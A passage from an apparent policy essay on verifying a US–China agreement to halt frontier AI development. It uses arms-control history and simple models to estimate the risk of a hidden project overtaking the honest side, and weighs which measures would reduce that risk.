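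The objection is more serious as a warning to the honest side, which gives up progress in exchange for a promise its partner may not intend to keep. One reply is that the side with more compute can restart its research. With 10 million American chips against China's 1.1 million, American research would be about three times as fast under the square-root rule. In the top row of the table, an American government that detected the project in time would have lost 3.7 months of lead on average, which it could regain in about five and a half months. China would have lost the agreement in exchange for a short delay.

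That reply fails if the delay lets China close the gap in chips. If China quadrupled its stock of chips during the agreement while America's stayed the same, American research would be only one and a half times as fast as China's, and recovering the lost lead would take eleven months. If the two stocks became equal, America would not recover the lead. The reply also fails if a hidden lead is decisive, or if the cheater's AI is so much better that it makes up for having fewer chips.

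It also fails if the honest government would rather not restart. In Gan's game, restarting is worthwhile only if the control the government would recover, weighted by the chance of surviving the race, exceeds the extra development cost plus the extra risk to everything else the country values. With the game's numbers, which include a 40 percent chance of catastrophe in a race, the two sides are 1.2 and 0.8, so the leader restarts. If that chance were above 53 percent and the other numbers stayed the same, the leader would do better to stay halted and let the cheater get ahead. The threat to resume racing is therefore least believable from the governments with the strongest reason to want a halt.

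The reader who raised the objection also suggested a more favorable view of the agreement, in which the United States would give up part of its lead in exchange for several years of safety research, knowing that China would cheat in small ways and eventually leave. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how dangerous the race would have been.

### How much undetected cheating is tolerable

Paul Nitze, an arms control adviser to President Reagan, faced a version of this question near the end of the Cold War, when he had to defend the INF Treaty, which banned medium-range missiles and which Russia later broke. Hafemeister quotes his definition of "effective verification", which required that the United States discover any militarily significant violation "in time to respond effectively" and deny the other side the benefit.

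In a speech of December 1987, included in the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988), Nitze admitted that the Soviet Union could hide a missile somewhere on its territory. Only inspections anywhere and at any time would offer hope of ruling that out, and he did not want Soviet inspectors to have the same right in America. But he argued that hidden missiles would be of little military use after a while, because the Soviet Union could not test them, train crews to use them or maintain bases for them without being noticed.

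Some missiles did escape notice. In 1990 East Germany announced that it was destroying its SS-23s, a type the treaty banned, and the United States learned for the first time that three Eastern European countries had them. Together they had 72, equal to about 4 percent of the number the Soviet Union destroyed under the treaty (1,846). Moscow said it had transferred them before the treaty took effect. Hafemeister considers the six clearer Soviet violations militarily insignificant. They included parking missiles just outside the agreed boundaries and refusing for ten days to let inspectors X-ray missiles leaving a factory.

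Nitze's argument about hidden missiles is much weaker for hidden chips. Hidden missiles become less useful as their crews lose practice, but a cheater can train a model on hidden chips and test it indoors.

In *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Scowcroft)*, Scowcroft (1989) asked the first President Bush whether a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons was in America's interest even though America could not detect all cheating. He thought the existing approach came close to treating any undetected cheating as unacceptable, and he suggested judging the military risk of each possible violation instead. An attached staff paper explained that a secret advantage of 500 weapons would probably not matter if both sides had 10,000, but might if both had 1,000. By the same logic, an agreement that lets legal research continue can tolerate more hidden chips than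 a full halt can.

The formula can be used to set a standard for which projects the honest state can tolerate. Suppose it will accept a 5 percent chance of being overtaken before it can respond. With a three-month response delay and a 10 percent monthly chance of detection, it can tolerate only projects that would need more than 31 months to overtake it. If the monthly chance of detection is 2 percent, the threshold rises to more than twelve and a half years. The table applies this standard to the two sizes of Chinese project considered earlier.

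| Project | Monthly detection | Chance of overtaking in time if copying continues | If copying stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the follower's chips | 10% | 25% | 0.2% |
| A fiftieth of the follower's chips | 2% | 64% | 2% |

Both projects meet the standard if they can copy nothing, but neither does if copying is unrestricted. The overtaking times come from a rough model that leaves out, among other things, the theft of a finished AI model. Even so, leaks seem to matter more than the exact number of hidden chips.

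James Baker, the first President Bush's secretary of state, extended Nitze's definition in 1992 when he told the Senate that verification should also reveal patterns of marginal violations, even if they posed no immediate risk. For AI, such a pattern might be dozens of small unapproved experiments that are each harmless alone but together produce a better training method.

Where to set the standard is partly a political choice. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to police a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Daley points out that neither number came from a seismic expert. The treaty signed that summer did not cover underground tests, the kind that needed inspections. According to the foreword to Krass's book on verification, disagreements about verification often conceal disagreements about whether arms control is desirable at all. Opponents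 of an AI agreement can likewise always object that there is another way to hide a data centre.

### Why governments refuse the inspections they need

More inspection would reduce undetected cheating, but it can also create security risks. Scowcroft's staff warned that near-perfect verification would expose American military sites to a potentially dangerous amount of spying. They also noted that making mobile missiles easier to count would make them easier to attack, which defeated the purpose of moving them.

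Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this problem is the main obstacle to arms control. In their model, one state may arm in secret while another watches it. If the future counts as much as the present, the first state complies when

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × A − k.

Here λ is the chance that a period of secret work succeeds, and τ is the chance that the other side detects work that has not yet succeeded. S is the part of the agreement's value that the other side can take away as punishment. A is how much more success is worth than being caught and punished, and k is the cost of the work.

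Suppose S is 10, A is 100 and k is 0.5. If the project has a 2 percent chance of success each month, inspectors need at least a 13 percent monthly chance of detecting it. If its chance of success is 1 percent, they need only a 4 percent chance. Slowing a covert project therefore reduces the amount of inspection an agreement needs.

The other requirement sets an upper limit on inspection. Inspectors who look for forbidden weapons also learn where a base is vulnerable and how good its other equipment is. If they learn too much, their government may choose to exploit the knowledge rather than keep the agreement. An agreement is therefore possible only if the inspected state can safely allow enough inspection to deter cheating. Coe and Vaynman show that without this danger some agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, because a state could open itself to as much inspection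 as was needed.

Their cases include Iraq, which had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but went on obstructing the most intrusive inspections. Its leaders believed the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow them. The obstruction kept other governments suspicious and contributed to the invasion of 2003. A state that blocks inspectors may therefore have nothing forbidden to hide, so its refusal is weaker evidence of cheating than it seems.

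Between the world wars, Britain resisted the inspections needed for a general limit on arms because it feared they would reveal its weaknesses. France insisted on them because it worried about Germany. The great powers did agree to limit large warships, which spies could count without inspections. Large data centres can also be monitored from outside, by satellite. Small sites and research are harder to check, because inspectors would have to enter laboratories that hold other secrets.

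Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be less dangerous at civilian sites in an open society than at military sites in a closed one. American AI companies are private, but their data centres also do military and intelligence work, and their most valuable secrets are the methods that inspectors would want to see. A rival that learned the layout of these data centres could also sabotage a restart more easily.

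Better technology may not stop inspections from exposing sensitive information. Daley warns that AI tools which help inspectors find a forbidden run also help them infer other things from the same data, such as a laboratory's schedule or how quickly a country could mobilise its chips. An inspected state also has to consider what a rival might extract from stored records in ten years. If it therefore shares less, the other side becomes less certain and asks for more.

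Daley's remedy is to separate evidence of compliance from all other information, so that the inspected state can check what inspectors collected and kept. In one such design, a data centre would give inspectors only cryptographic fingerprints of its network traffic. Inspectors would later pick random samples, and a sealed computer on the site would examine them and report only whether the data centre's work broke the rules. Nobody has shown that such a system would withstand a hostile government.

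### Monitoring for warning alone

Two governments could also agree to monitor each other's AI development without agreeing to stop it. Daley describes a deal in which the United States and China would each declare every training run above a certain size in advance and let the other monitor it. This would make it harder for either country to surprise the other.

Under such a deal, cheating harms the honest state much less, because that state never stopped its own AI work and has nothing to restart. A rival that hid a training run would still gain some surprise. But the deal would give no extra time for safety research, which is the main reason to want a halt.

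Daley expects both governments to want this kind of monitoring only if both expect development to continue, neither believes that a small lead would become permanent, and an emergency effort to catch up would cost more than secrecy is worth. The arrangement is therefore easiest to reach when being cheated would do the least harm. A leader that expected a decisive advantage would refuse, because warning its rival could erase that advantage.

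A lightly monitored agreement might still come first. In a 2026 book, Vaynman finds that domestic political uncertainty can lead rivals to arms control in two ways. Rivals that had relied on informal understandings hedge with lightly monitored agreements, while those that expected deception take a calculated risk on intensive verification. The United States and China have only informal understandings about AI so far, but each also expects the other to deceive it, so either kind of agreement is possible.

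### Which measures help most

The table shows how several measures would change the chance of being overtaken by the twelve-month project. The overtaking times of 13.5 and 14.9 months come from Gan, and the last row uses the earlier estimate for a project that cannot copy. Under the square-root rule, slowing the follower's own research by a quarter would require removing about 44 percent of its chips.

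| Measure | What changes | Chance at 10% detection | Chance at 2% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 39% | 83% |
| Earlier detection | Monthly chance doubles | 13% | 69% |
| Faster restart | Response delay falls from 3 months to 1 | 31% | 80% |
| Fewer hidden chips | Overtaking time rises to 13.5 months | 33% | 81% |
| Less leakage | Copying halves, overtaking time rises to 14.9 months | 29% | 79% |
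| A quarter of the chips and no leakage | Overtaking time rises to 60 months | 0.2% | 32% |

Responding a month sooner reduces the chance of being overtaken by as much as adding a month to the overtaking time. The size of the reduction depends on the monthly chance of detecting the hidden project. If that chance is 10 percent, each extra month cuts the chance of being overtaken by a tenth, but if it is 2 percent, each extra month cuts it by only a fiftieth. A government with poor inspectors therefore gains little from modest improvements in response time or overtaking time, and has to slow the hidden project drastically.

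Earlier detection looks like the best single measure, but it is also the one governments are most likely to refuse. To keep the chance of being overtaken by the twelve-month project at 5 percent, inspectors would need a 28 percent chance each month of finding it. By Gan's formula, that would take about six times as much monitoring as the two countries in the main example would pay for.

Preparing for a faster restart doesn't require the honest state to admit foreign inspectors, and it can do much of the preparation alone. But a state that can restart in weeks can also break out of the agreement that quickly, so its rival will want to know why it is keeping its teams and chips ready.

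Reducing the number of hidden chips works best before the agreement begins, while sales records are recent and owners have had little time to move their chips. Limits on new chips can help afterwards. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity would lengthen Gan's overtaking time to 13.3 months.

Leakage is harder to control because the remedies conflict with other parts of an agreement. Plan A relies on publishing research so that everyone can see what is being developed, and inspectors need to know about a method to recognise it. Gan's simple formula implies that cutting either the follower's copying or its own research by 10 percent adds only about 0.6 months. Preventing the theft of a finished AI model might do more than trying to keep methods secret in general, since one theft can save a small project years of work.

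Plan A would make the build-up of chips reversible by letting each side destroy the other's new data centres or switch off its chips. This is meant to limit the damage if the agreement collapses, and does little to lower the chance that a hidden project overtakes. Forethought considers reversibility central to the plan.

A critic of the AI Futures Project's plan doubts that governments would accept such an arrangement. If China's economy depended less on AI chips than America's, China might trigger the destruction just to gain an advantage. An unstable leader might trigger it for no good reason. Nuclear deterrence also has a clear alarm, since radar can detect incoming missiles, while the sign of a dangerous AI breakthrough might be a committee of experts who disagree. The plan also doesn't include a way for the two governments to settle smaller disputes. In one scene, the American and Chinese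 presidents settle an argument over a new training method by shouting and threatening each other.

The AI Futures Project replied that it had deliberately left these procedures open and would welcome better ones, and that even a loose arrangement would improve on the present. That may be true, but the calculation above omits the cost the critic identified. If there were a 2 percent chance each year that somebody used the switches for an unrelated reason, the chance of it happening at least once in ten years would be 18 percent. Procedures for minor disputes would probably reduce that risk, so negotiators should not postpone them.

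Shorter terms can prevent overtaking, because a halt that ends before the overtaking time has passed leaves the honest state ahead. But this works only if development actually restarts when the term ends. If governments meet on a review date, find no evidence of cheating and renew the halt, a hidden project continues. Review dates are still useful for lowering limits and tightening inspections as the overtaking time shrinks.

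A real restart has a large downside. Against the twelve-month project, the honest state would lose up to four and a half months of its six-month lead during a nine-month halt. It would then have to run at full speed for another nine months to win that back, assuming the cheater stayed at half speed, so the two countries would spend half their time racing.
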